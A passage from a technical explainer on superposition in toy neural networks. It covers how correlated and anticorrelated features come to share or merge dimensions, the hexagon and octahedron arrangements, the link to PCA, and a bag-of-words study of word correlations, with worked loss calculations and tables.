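| Exact loss and polygon critical points | Exactly one active at a time | Equal frequency and importance; polygon results in two dimensions |
| Recovery for any combination of k active features | None | Features are 0 or 1 |
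| Recovery for most random inputs | Independent | Features are 0 or 1 |

The block theorem and the spectral theory apply to correlated features too, but only if the network uses all its capacity. The evidence that networks do so comes from 3,200 networks with independent features. Correlated features might make it worthwhile to leave some capacity unused, for example by storing two features 60 degrees apart.

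When features are not independent, the quadratic model's penalty on overlap between two features depends on how often they are active together. Suppose that positive and negative values are equally likely and that the signs and sizes of active features are independent, but that features can be active together in any pattern. The squared overlap (W_i · W_j)² then has a weight of 2q_ij/p² in the loss, where q_ij is the probability that features i and j are both active. For independent features, q_ij = p², so the weight is the original 2. If two features are always active together, the weight is 2/p, or 10 at p = 0.2. If they are never active together, it is zero.

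Correlation also adds a term that links the errors in different features' squared lengths. The loss no longer depends only on lengths and dimensionalities, because D_i counts the squared overlap with every feature equally.

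## How does correlation decide which features share a dimension?

In the quadratic model, an overlap between two features adds more to the loss the more often they are active together. The same is true in the ReLU model, where the sign of the overlap also matters. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on correlated and anticorrelated features. The networks stored correlated features in orthogonal directions when there was room, placed them close together when there wasn't, and merged them into one direction when space was too limited even for that. Anticorrelated features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

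### How often are two features active together?

The features in a correlated set are all active or all absent, while an anticorrelated set has at most one active feature. If S is the probability that a whole set is absent, then at the same S, each feature is active less often in an anticorrelated set than in a correlated one. For example, if S = 0.9 and each set has two features, a correlated feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs and an anticorrelated one on 5 per cent. Here p always means the probability that a single feature is active.

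The correlation coefficient poorly predicts how two sparse features will interfere. At p = 0.05, it is 0.74 for two features in a correlated set, but only −0.04 for two features that are never active together. The second value is close to zero because both features are usually zero, so their values match on most inputs.

A more useful number is t, the share of inputs with both features active among those with at least one active. It is 1 in a correlated set, 0 in an anticorrelated set, and p/(2 − p) for independent features, or about 0.026 at p = 0.05. Rare independent features are therefore almost as unlikely to be active together as anticorrelated ones, which is why they can also form antipodal pairs.

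### Two features in one dimension

The smallest network shows how t affects the best arrangement. It has two features of equal importance and frequency, one hidden dimension and no bias. We can compare three sets of weights. W = [1, 0] stores the first feature and drops the second, W = [1, −1] stores both in opposite directions, and W = [1/√2, 1/√2] merges them.

Suppose first that both features are active, with independent strengths x_1 and x_2.

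- Dropping the second feature causes an error of x_2², which has a mean of 1/3.
- With opposite directions, the total squared error has a mean of 1/3, as in the earlier calculation for independent features.
- With merged directions, both outputs equal the average strength. The total squared error is (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which has a mean of 1/12.

Now suppose exactly one feature is active, and each is equally likely to be the active one. Dropping the second feature causes no error half the time and a mean error of 1/3 the other half, so the average is 1/6. Opposite directions cause no error. Merged directions give both outputs half the active feature's strength, so each is wrong by that amount, and the mean total error is again 1/6.

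To get the expected error on inputs with at least one active feature, we weight the first case by t and the second by 1 − t:

| Weights | Formula | Anticorrelated, t = 0 | Independent at p = 0.1, t = 0.053 | t = 0.4 | Correlated, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0], one dropped | 1/6 + t/6 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| [1, −1], opposite | t/3 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2], merged | 1/6 − t/12 | 0.167 | 0.162 | 0.133 | 0.083 |

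The opposite pair has a lower error than merging if t/3 < 1/6 − t/12, which simplifies to t < 2/5, meaning that both features are active on fewer than two fifths of the inputs on which either is active. For independent features, t = 2/5 corresponds to p = 4/7, the threshold from the earlier comparison of the same network.

These formulas compare weights of fixed size. A trained network can also adjust the size, but this makes little difference. For features that share a direction, 1/√2 is already the best size at every t. The best size for opposite weights grows slightly with t, which moves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.41.

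Merging correlated features gives a lower loss than dropping one whenever p is below 1, even if the network uses a bias to output the dropped feature's mean. The expected loss over all inputs is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping and p/12 for merging. At p = 0.1, these losses are 0.031 and 0.008. Merging works because the features appear together, so their average strength is a fair guess at each, although the difference between them is lost.

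The calculation assumes that each feature is equally likely to appear alone. Many real features don't fit this assumption. For example, every poodle is a dog, but most dogs are not poodles. If the second feature never appears without the first, [1, 0] makes no error when only one feature is active. It then has the same expected error as [1, −1] at every t, so storing the rarer feature opposite the common one has no benefit.

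### Choosing partners in two dimensions

With more features and dimensions, a network can avoid putting correlated features in the same dimension by pairing them with features from other sets. Elhage and colleagues trained several networks to store two correlated pairs in two dimensions, and several others to store two anticorrelated pairs. They rotated and flipped the results to make them easy to compare. Features in a correlated pair were at right angles to each other, while those in an anticorrelated pair pointed in opposite directions.

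The formulas above explain both results. The table gives the total expected loss at p = 0.1 for three arrangements, with weights of the same fixed sizes and no biases.

| Arrangement | Two correlated pairs | Two anticorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature opposite the other member of its own pair | 2p/3 = 0.067 | 0 |
| Each feature opposite a member of the other pair | 2p²/3 = 0.007 | 2p²/3 = 0.007 |
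| Each pair merged, with a dimension to itself | p/6 = 0.017 | 2p/3 = 0.067 |

Suppose fur and ears are one correlated pair of features, and windows and doors are the other. If fur and ears point in opposite directions, they interfere every time an animal appears. If fur is opposite windows and ears are opposite doors, the opposite features interfere only when a picture contains both an animal and a building. The two arrangements have the same Gram matrix up to a reordering of the features, and every feature dimensionality D_i is 1/2 in both, but the loss of the first arrangement is ten times that of the second.

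Storing anticorrelated features in opposite directions causes no error, even if one member of each pair is active on every input. Elhage and colleagues relate this to theories of how the brain encodes information. A network that represents only one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, but one that must represent every item at once without interference can't use superposition. For example, a person can reach for only one of several well-separated targets at a time, but neurons that encode the spatial frequencies in an image must be able to represent white noise, which contains all of them.

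The order of preference depends on p. For two correlated pairs, the loss from merging grows in proportion to p, while the loss from pairing across sets grows with p², and the two losses are equal at p = 1/4. Above that value, merging each pair has the lower loss, even though the network could still place the members of each pair at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store three correlated pairs in two dimensions, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. A small angle between correlated features can be better than a large one. Suppose other features force the two members of a pair to point 60 degrees apart. When both are active, each readout is the feature's own strength plus half its partner's, so both outputs are too high. The network can correct much of this by shortening the vectors. The best squared length is 0.69, which gives a total expected error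 of 0.036. If the features point 120 degrees apart instead, both readouts are too low, so the vectors have to be longer. The best squared length is 1.37, and the error is 0.083.

An active partner implies that the feature is active too, so the partner's positive contribution tends to move the feature's output towards its true value. Researchers call this constructive interference. The advantage depends on adjusting the vectors' lengths, though. If both vectors had length one, the error would be higher at 60 degrees (0.167) than at 120 degrees (0.125), because the ReLU limits how far the output can fall.

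Another experiment used three dimensions and two correlated sets of three features. Training tended to arrange the features as an octahedron, which has three antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes. Each pair contained one feature from each set, so the features within a set were orthogonal to each other, as in the two-dimensional case. Training reached this arrangement in distinct stages, visible as steps in the loss. The network first learned a linear solution like that of PCA, then a better one that relied on the ReLU. The route varied between runs, and Elhage and colleagues presume that it depended on which arrangement was closest at the end of an early stage.

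These experiments support the order of preference in very small networks with sets of features that are either perfectly linked or perfectly exclusive. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of unequal or correlated features and meant only to point out striking cases. Shi and colleagues also stress that the geometry depends on the full distribution of the features and on the training objective, not just on correlation. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replace these artificial sets with the correlations between words in internet text.

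### Locally orthogonal sets

When a larger network keeps correlated features orthogonal, each correlated set can form what Elhage and colleagues call a local almost-orthogonal basis. They trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten correlated features. The network as a whole was in superposition, since it had twice as many features as dimensions, but its Gram matrix showed almost no overlap between features in the same set.

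Ten orthogonal directions fill a ten-dimensional space, so each set uses all of it, and features share dimensions only with features from the other set. If all the directions have length one and each set is exactly orthogonal, the squared projections of either set onto any feature's direction add up to 1. The denominator of D_i is then 2, so every feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, whatever the angles between the two sets. The individual scores therefore can't show that correlated features are orthogonal to each other, but the Gram matrix can.

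When only one set is active, its features don't interfere with each other, so the inner product with W_i returns each active feature's strength exactly. The ReLU sets the outputs for the other set to zero, as they should be, if those features' overlaps with the active features are all negative or zero. Two orthogonal sets that each fill the space meet this condition only if every feature points exactly opposite one feature of the other set. Errors then arise only when both sets are active, which happens with probability p².

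This suggests a way to study a network without first undoing all its superposition. An analyst could restrict the inputs to a narrow range, such as photographs of animals, and assume that the features active on those inputs are orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local non-superposition" assumption. PCA finds orthogonal directions, so it can't recover features whose directions overlap. But if the assumption held in real networks, it could justify using PCA on the hidden vectors from those inputs.

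Even then, PCA would not always find the individual features. It ranks directions by how much the hidden vectors vary along them. When a correlated set is active in the toy data, its features' strengths vary independently and have the same variance, so the hidden vectors vary equally in every direction within the space the set spans. PCA could identify that space but not the ten feature directions within it. It could identify those too if the features' strengths had different variances.

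The assumption also requires a range of inputs on which no more features are active than there are dimensions, because fifteen correlated features, for example, can't all be orthogonal in ten dimensions. The analyst has to choose this range correctly, since a sample that mixes animals and buildings brings back the overlaps between the two sets of features.

Elhage and colleagues compare these local bases to earlier work by Cheung and others, who stored several independent models in one set of parameters. Their setup can be seen as an extreme case of correlated sets, in which all of one model's features are active together while the other models' features are not.

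### Do the same features share a dimension in different networks?

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that correlations between features undermine one way of detecting polysemantic neurons, which is to compare separately trained networks. If chance decided which features shared a neuron, a neuron that responded to a single feature would have a counterpart in each network, while a neuron that mixed cats with cars in one network would mix cats with something else in the next. But if the data determine which features can share a dimension with little interference, networks trained on similar data may form the same mixtures, and an analyst could mistake a recurring mixture for a single feature.

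How much the data determine which features share a dimension depends on the kind of correlation. Sixty equal and independent features can form 30 antipodal pairs in about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways, all with the same loss, so two networks would almost never form the same pairs. Four features can form two pairs in only three ways. If the features come in two anticorrelated pairs, only matching each feature with its anticorrelated partner gives perfect reconstruction, and we would expect that arrangement to recur across networks. If they come in two correlated pairs, matching the correlated features with each other is bad, and the other two arrangements are equally good. With two correlated sets of ten, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, equally good ways to match features across the sets. Mutual exclusion is therefore a better guide to which features share a dimension than positive correlation, which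 mostly determines which features do not.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested recurrence directly. They trained small networks to compress evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and then choose the class with the most evidence. The networks had no ReLU, and the training objective was classification rather than reconstruction. For seven classes in two dimensions, the researchers compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, under three conditions:

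- With independent inputs, the angles between class directions varied greatly from network to network.
- With paired inputs, in which two classes received evidence at the same time, the members of each pair were orthogonal but the rest of the arrangement varied.
- In the third condition, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together. The networks arranged the classes in nearly identical ways, apart from rotation.

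Each condition included 45 pairs of networks. The paired condition agrees with the toy models, since correlation put the partners at right angles without determining everything else. It also shows that the preference for right angles doesn't depend on the ReLU or on squared error.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that an adversarial attack designed for one network might work on another if correlations gave both the same arrangement of features. The experiment by Stevinson and colleagues supported this. Attacks transferred to the second network 5 per cent of the time with independent inputs, 33 per cent with paired inputs and 98 per cent with the ring.

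The same study looked at image classifiers trained on four standard datasets. Each classifier had a narrow layer just before its output, and the researchers treated each class's weight vector as a feature direction. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the overlaps between classes. The overlap patterns of different networks had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The correlations were high even when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, so the agreement doesn't come only from a shortage of dimensions.

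These overlaps don't follow the toy model's rule for exclusive features. The directions for "cat" and "dog" were relatively close, although the rule might lead us to expect them to be opposite because each image has only one label. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the visual features that cats and dogs share. The result is good evidence that data shape the geometry consistently, but weaker evidence about which unrelated features share a neuron.

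Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that two small language models shared patterns of interference between features with unrelated meanings, and that interventions based on these patterns also affected larger models.

Some groupings do depend on chance, such as those that random starting weights cause in networks with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues describe how either noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can preserve them. These groupings would differ between networks, so comparing networks could still expose some polysemantic neurons. A neuron that doesn't recur is therefore suspect, though one that does may still be polysemantic.

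Several standard measures of similarity between networks use the hidden vectors directly, so their results depend on each network's Gram matrix. In an analysis by Shi and colleagues, two networks with identical features arranged differently could appear less alike than two networks that shared only some features. A low score may therefore reflect a difference in which features share a dimension, even when both networks represent the same features.

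Cammarata disputes the premise that real neurons combine unrelated things merely because these don't interfere, and thinks why things share a neuron matters more than exactly how many neurons are mixed. Cammarata proposes that during training a neuron comes to detect new things, each related to something it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If many neurons develop like this, similar groupings could recur because the things grouped are related, without any need to save space.

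Two uses of a neuron can also have a common output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both when the topic is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. This shared output explains the grouping without superposition, although the two topics also look like good candidates for sharing a dimension under the toy model's rule, since they are unrelated and presumably rarely appear together.

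## When do correlated features form a hexagon, and when do they merge?

Three correlated pairs of features cannot all have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store such pairs in two dimensions and varied how often the pairs were active. When the pairs were rarely active, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair next to each other. When they were active more often, the features within each pair merged, one pair after another.

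| Probability p that a pair is active (approximate) | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

The three pairs have identical statistics, so the data doesn't determine which one merges first. In another set of runs with three correlated pairs, some pairs merged only because training failed to find better weights.

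### What merging keeps and what it loses

If a and b are the strengths of the two partners, we can describe the pair equally well by its principal components, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which together determine a and b. Because a and b are zero on the same inputs, the first component has 7 − 6p times the variance of the second, or 6.4 times at p = 0.1. A network with only one direction for the pair therefore does best when it keeps (a + b)/√2 and loses (a − b)/√2.

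If both partners have the direction w and their strengths are a and b, the pair contributes aw + bw = (a + b)w to the hidden vector. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore produce the same hidden vector as 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8. The decoder's only input is the hidden vector, so even a complicated decoder must give the same output in all three cases. It minimizes squared error by outputting half the sum for each partner.

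If fur and ears merge, the network still represents that an animal is present and how prominent its fur and ears are in total, but not which is more prominent. How much information this loses depends on the sum. If a + b is 1.9, both strengths must be between 0.9 and 1, but if the sum is 1, either strength could be anything from 0 to 1.

The loss is easy to overlook in ordinary measures of accuracy. When a merged pair has a dimension to itself, the reconstruction misses a fraction 1/(8 − 6p) of each feature's variance, about 14 per cent at p = 0.1. Most of a rare feature's variance comes from whether it is active at all, and merging preserves that. Shi and colleagues note that merging may count as a failure under a method designed to find separate directions for correlated properties. Whether it is one depends on which features a researcher is looking for, since a merged direction for fur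 and ears is a good detector of animals.

### Why rare pairs stay apart

In the hexagon, the hidden vector still contains the difference between partners. If only one pair is active, the vector lies in the 60-degree sector between the partners' directions. No other single pair can produce a vector in that sector, so the sector identifies the active pair. Because the partners' directions are not parallel, the vector's two coordinates then determine a and b exactly.

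The toy network's decoder is simpler and recovers only part of the difference. If the hexagon is regular, each direction has squared length 2/3 and the biases are zero, then an active pair with strengths a and b produces outputs of 2/3 × (a + b/2) and 2/3 × (b + a/2). Their sum is correct, but their difference is only a third of a − b. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 come out as 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.5 if the pair has merged.

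To see how far apart partners should be, we can space the centres of the three pairs 120 degrees apart and vary the angle between partners. The overlaps in this table are for directions of length one. The last column gives the mean total squared error when exactly one pair is active, with the best common length for each angle and no biases.

| Angle between partners | Overlap with partner | Overlaps with the other four features | Error with one pair active |
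|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.87, −0.50, −0.50, −0.87 | 0.159 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, −1 | 0.056 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0, −0.50, −0.50, −0.87 | 0.072 |
| 0° | 1 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.083 |

Placing partners at right angles here would put each feature 30 degrees from a member of another pair, which causes large false readings. When partners are 30 degrees apart or less, there are no false readings, but the decoder recovers very little of the difference between partners. The error is lowest, at 0.054, when partners are about 55 degrees apart. The hexagon is then nearly regular, with partners slightly closer to each other than to their other neighbours. Negative biases reduce the regular hexagon's error further, to about 0.04, but don't help merged pairs.

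### Why frequent pairs merge

The hexagon's advantage depends on the pairs being active one at a time. Suppose a second pair in the regular hexagon above is also active, with both of its features at strength 0.5. Before the ReLU, it shifts the difference between the first pair's two outputs by 0.5, in a direction that depends on which side of the first pair it lies. This outweighs the first pair's own contribution to the difference, (a − b)/3, which is never larger than 1/3 in size. If both pairs have merged, partners receive the same interference, so it can't create a false difference between them.

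When features are common enough for the ReLU to make little difference, we can calculate the benefit of merging from the linear network. Let v = p/3 − p²/4 be the variance of each feature and c = (p − p²)/4 the covariance of two partners. With the best equal lengths for a linear network, the Gram matrix has diagonal entries of 1/3 and partner entries of (cos δ)/3, where δ is the angle between partners. Multiplying each entry of the Gram matrix by the matching covariance and adding up the results gives the variance that the network retains:

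2v + 2c cos δ.

For correlated pairs, the covariance c between partners is positive, so the network retains the most variance when the angle δ between them is 0 and they merge. At p = 0.5, merged pairs retain 53 per cent of the total variance of 6v, while a regular hexagon retains 43 per cent. For independent features, c is zero, so the network retains the same variance at any δ.

This is the PCA solution. The sums of the three pairs all have the same variance, which is larger than the variance of any difference when p is below 1. PCA therefore keeps two dimensions from the space of the three sums, either by placing three merged pairs 120 degrees apart or, equally well, by storing two pairs' sums and dropping the third pair. If the features are active on every input, c falls to zero because their strengths are independent. The sums and differences then have equal variance, so merging partners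 no longer captures more variance than the alternatives.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA favoured as features become more correlated and superposition as they become sparser. Features that are both sparse and correlated can lead to a mixture, such as a network with one merged pair and two separate ones.

PCA doesn't always make correlated features indistinguishable. Prieto and colleagues point out that it does so here because all the principal components of these artificial pairs carry significant variance. Two dimensions are already too few for the three sums, so they can't also hold the differences. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, with each feature most strongly correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network found much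 the same solution as PCA, which arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs. Adding dimensions therefore moved this network away from the PCA solution, as lower frequency did in the experiment with three pairs.

### Six independent features can also form a hexagon

Chen and colleagues calculated that when exactly one feature is active at a time, a hexagon is a critical point with a lower loss than a pentagon. Correlation therefore may not be what creates the hexagon, although Elhage and colleagues remark that six independent features do not form one.

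Jain (2025), in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, observed the hexagon in training. The networks had two hidden dimensions and six equally important features, each active on about 6 per cent of inputs, with no correlation built in. Some random starting weights led to a hexagon and others to a pentagon. In a pentagon run, the feature the network failed to learn had a high loss but received only small updates throughout training, which suggested that it was stuck. When Jain restarted this run, changing only the missing feature's starting weights to those it had in a hexagon run, the network formed a hexagon.

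The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns slopes of the loss into weight updates, also mattered. Three common optimizers (Adam, AdamW and RMSProp) produced either shape, depending on the starting weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent left features unlearned in every setting Jain tried. This was a small project by one independent researcher, so it doesn't show how often hexagons form. But a few examples are enough to show that they can form without correlation.

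Jain describes an approximate calculation by Tom Henighan that favours five features in a plane over six. It compares the loss from storing features with the loss from ignoring them, but counts interference only between nearest neighbours. Henighan and colleagues also found pentagons when they gave a two-dimensional network thousands of rare features and plenty of data. So independent features can form a hexagon, but they don't reliably do so.

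Correlation affects the order of the features around the hexagon. Six features can go around a circle in 60 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. If the features are independent and otherwise alike, all 60 are equally good. Only eight place every feature next to its correlated partner.

Correlation also changes the lengths of the feature vectors and the biases. In the independent hexagon, neighbours interfere destructively. Chen and colleagues calculated a best length of 1.32 (a squared length of 1.74) and a best bias of −0.62, so the network outputs zero for any feature weaker than about 0.35. In the correlated hexagon, an active feature's partner interferes constructively and raises the feature's output, so the vectors can be shorter. Their squared length is 2/3 in the example without biases.

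### Why feature dimensionality misses the change

Feature dimensionality D_i is the same for the hexagon and the merged pairs. Take one feature from each pair, so that the three directions are 120 degrees apart and form a triangle. Their partners form a second triangle, which is the first one rotated by the angle between partners. If all the directions have length one, the squared projections of each triangle add up to 3/2 in every direction, because a triangle is a tight frame. The two triangles together give 3, however far we rotate one of them, so

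D_i = 1/3

for every feature at every angle, including zero.

The overlaps in the earlier table confirm this. At both 60 degrees and zero degrees, a feature's squared overlaps with itself and the other five features are two values of 1 and four of 1/4, which add up to 3. The six dimensionalities add up to 2 in each case, so a network that has merged the two features in every pair still appears to use its two dimensions fully.

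Other measures don't detect the change either. The matrix WWᵀ, on which Ivanov and colleagues base their theory, equals three times the identity matrix at every angle, so its eigenvalues don't change. In both a regular hexagon and three merged pairs, each feature has one overlap of size 1 and four of size 1/2 with the other features. Reversing every second arrow of the hexagon produces the merged pairs and changes only the signs of the overlaps.

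The signed entries of the Gram matrix differ between the regular hexagon and the merged arrangement. In the hexagon, a feature's largest overlap in magnitude is −1, with the feature opposite it, and its overlap with its partner is 1/2. After merging, its overlap with its partner is 1, and the two have identical rows. To detect the merging, a researcher has to know which features are partners and keep the signs.

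The reconstruction error on a − b is also lower for the hexagon than for a merged pair. When one pair is active, the mean of (a − b)² is 1/6. A merged pair has identical outputs, so its mean squared error on the difference is 1/6, or 0.167. The regular hexagon with squared lengths of 2/3 recovers a third of the difference, which reduces the error to (2/3)² × 1/6, or 0.074.

The scores are exactly 1/3 only if the vectors have equal lengths. A trained network with one merged pair and two separate pairs may use different lengths or uneven angles, which can move the scores away from 1/3. Such a shift would show that the arrangement is uneven, but not which pair had merged.

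### From a PCA-like stage to an octahedron

Networks can also pass through a PCA-like stage during training. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their octahedron experiment, which had two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. In the octahedron, the first set's directions can be taken as the three coordinate axes, and the second set's directions are then those axes reversed.

This fits the order of preference for correlated features, since features in the same set are orthogonal and interference occurs only when both sets are active. With unit-length directions and no biases, each of the three antipodal pairs contributes p²/3 to the expected loss, for a total of p².

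PCA, the best linear solution, has a loss of p/4. In each set, the component with the most variance is the total strength of the three features. Its variance is 10 − 9p times that of any other component, or 9.1 times at p = 0.1. PCA therefore uses two dimensions for the two totals and the third for one difference within a set. It loses the other three differences, each with a variance of p/12. The octahedron has the lower loss when p is below 1/4. The table shows how the loss falls at p = 0.1.

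| What the network stores | Expected loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with each output at the feature's mean | 0.185 |
| The two totals | 0.033 |
| The two totals and one difference | 0.025 |
| All six features as an octahedron | 0.010 |

The linear solution comes first because the weights are small at the start of training. The readouts are then close to zero, and the best bias for each feature is its mean, p/2. This bias is positive, so the ReLU passes small changes in the readouts through unaltered, and the network is effectively linear. In a linear network with small weights, gradient descent strengthens each component of the input at a rate proportional to its variance. At p = 0.1, the totals therefore grow about nine times as fast as the differences, so features in the same set at first move in nearly the same direction. Chen and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on linear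 networks in which training also learns the larger components first.

The ReLU allows a better arrangement than PCA, which needs two perpendicular dimensions for the two totals. If the sets are rarely active together, the ReLU can distinguish them even when their totals point in opposite directions along a single line. This leaves two dimensions in which the features of each set can spread out into a triangle. The two triangles face each other, with one rotated by 60 degrees, and form a triangular antiprism. When the features in each triangle are at right angles to one another, the antiprism is a regular octahedron.

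Some networks moved straight into the antiprism, while others organized their features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues relate the early stage to work by Hu and others, who showed that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation first. The toy data don't exactly meet the conditions of that theorem. Elhage and colleagues also compare the later spreading of the features to results by Saxe and others on hierarchical features, where the vectors for related items began together and then split into branches. Saxe and others analysed the order of the branching rather than the angles between the branches, but Elhage and colleagues think the analysis could probably extend to the toy model.

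## What arrangement do the correlations in real text produce?

In the toy data so far, features with a built-in correlation were either always active together or never active together. Words in real text follow looser patterns. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely without guaranteeing it, and each word is correlated with many others in this way. Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU network on these patterns. Related words ended up with similar directions, and the months lay in order around a circle. They argue that treating interference as mere noise can't explain this arrangement, because interference from related words can help the network reconstruct a word.

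The study addresses a puzzle described in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Researchers kept finding meaningful arrangements of features in language models, such as the days of the week in order around a circle. But if features overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate, the angles between them shouldn't mean much. In a review published with the post, a reader replied that the full set of correlations between features nearly determines where their vectors go. Prieto and colleagues tested a similar idea on data whose features they knew.

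### Words as features

They call their data Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). It comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles divided into records, each of which is a line or a paragraph. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records and has one number per word, which is 1 if the word occurs in those records and 0 otherwise. This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation.

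The network is the same as in the earlier toy models, with output ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and the baseline is a linear network. Each word is a feature, so n is 10,000 and the true value of every feature is known. A word is either present or absent, whereas the earlier features varied in strength. Two words that always occurred together would therefore be identical in this data, and merging them would lose no information.

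The blocks overlap, so neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 records. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring blocks on the same side of the split, most of the text in the validation samples also appears in the training samples, and the validation scores are weak evidence of performance on new text. A replication on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, used non-overlapping blocks of ten records and produced the same kinds of clusters and circles.

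### When interference helps

The network's output for feature i is

x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i).

The sum over j is the interference. If features are rare and independent, the interference contains almost no information about x_i. The network's best option is then to keep ‖W_i‖² close to 1, so that the feature's own term carries the signal, and to use the ReLU and a negative bias to remove the interference. Prieto and colleagues call this interference filtering.

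Correlated features allow another solution. Suppose that "pet" appears in a text exactly when either "cat" or "dog" does, and that "cat" and "dog" never appear together. Two dimensions can store all three words with this Gram matrix:

| | cat | dog | pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| **dog** | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **pet** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For a text that contains "cat" and "pet", the output for "cat" is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, the output for "dog" is −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, and the output for "pet" is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. The reconstruction is perfect without a ReLU or a bias. Each active word supplies two thirds of its own output, and interference from the other active word supplies the remaining third.

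The directions of "cat" and "dog" are 120 degrees apart, with "pet" halfway between them. This arrangement, the triangle with one arrow reversed, caused false readings when the features were independent. The same geometry can therefore be harmful or ideal, depending on which features occur together.

The example works because the data never use the third dimension available to three features. The value for "pet" is always the sum of the other two, so the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together, has rank 2. More generally, the best linear network makes WᵀW a projection onto the m principal components with the most variance. A projection leaves unchanged any vector that already lies in the subspace it projects onto. If the covariance has rank at most m, all the data lie in such a subspace once the bias has accounted for the mean, and the reconstruction is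 exact. The interference on feature i must then equal

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i,

which is proportional to the feature's true value. A shorter vector leaves more of the work to the other features.

Real covariances are only approximately low-rank, so the variance outside the top m components becomes error, which can produce false readings for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false readings, so one network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

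Prieto and colleagues distinguish the two by how well a linear decoder recovers a feature. They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A feature whose direction overlaps with another's is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder reaches a chosen R², and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder does. The three words in the example are in linear superposition, since a linear decoder reaches an R² of 1 for each. Two independent features stored as an antipodal pair are in nonlinear superposition at any threshold above 1/2 that the ReLU decoder can reach, because a linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance.

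Linear superposition of more features than dimensions depends on correlation between the features. For uncorrelated features, the R² values under the best linear decoder are leverage scores, which add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. Three uncorrelated features in two dimensions therefore have an average R² of at most 2/3, while the correlated features "cat", "dog" and "pet" all reach 1.

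*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) builds this dependence on the data into a measure called effective interference, which combines the overlap between two learned features with how often and how strongly they are active together. A positive value means the pair's interaction makes the reconstruction larger, which the paper calls constructive, and a negative value means it makes the reconstruction smaller. "Constructive" has a slightly different meaning here, since a larger reconstruction can overshoot the true value.

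### Why narrow layers and weight decay favour projection

Weight decay discourages large weights by steadily shrinking them during training. Prieto and colleagues compare the total squared weight, ‖W‖²_F, that the two solutions need. Filtering needs a squared length of about 1 for each stored feature, or about n in total if the network stores all n features. A projection onto m dimensions needs exactly m, because ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the diagonal entries of WᵀW, which for a projection equals its rank. For 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, filtering needs about 10,000 and the projection needs 800.

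If ten words always occur together, storing them in one common direction takes less weight than storing them separately. When each word's vector has squared length 1/10 in that direction, each output is the sum of ten contributions of 1/10, which is 1, and the ten vectors use one unit of squared weight in total. Storing each word separately at full length uses ten units and doesn't reduce the reconstruction error any further. If each word has a small probability p of occurring and each unit of squared weight adds λ to the loss, separate storage is worthwhile only when λ is below about p, but the common direction is worthwhile until λ reaches about 10p.

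The figure of one unit per filtered feature is approximate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found vector lengths close to either 0 or 1 in toy networks that stored only about m features. Tighter packing can require longer vectors. In the best pentagon for inputs with one active feature, for example, each vector has a squared length of about 1.37. A filtering network can also use less weight by dropping features, so the total of n applies only if it stores them all.

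A narrow layer favours projection even without weight decay. The first few principal components of correlated data hold much of the variance, so a dimension used for one of them helps reconstruct many features, while a dimension used for an antipodal pair helps reconstruct only two. As the layer gets wider, each remaining component holds less variance, so storing separate features becomes more useful by comparison.

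### Twelve features in a circle

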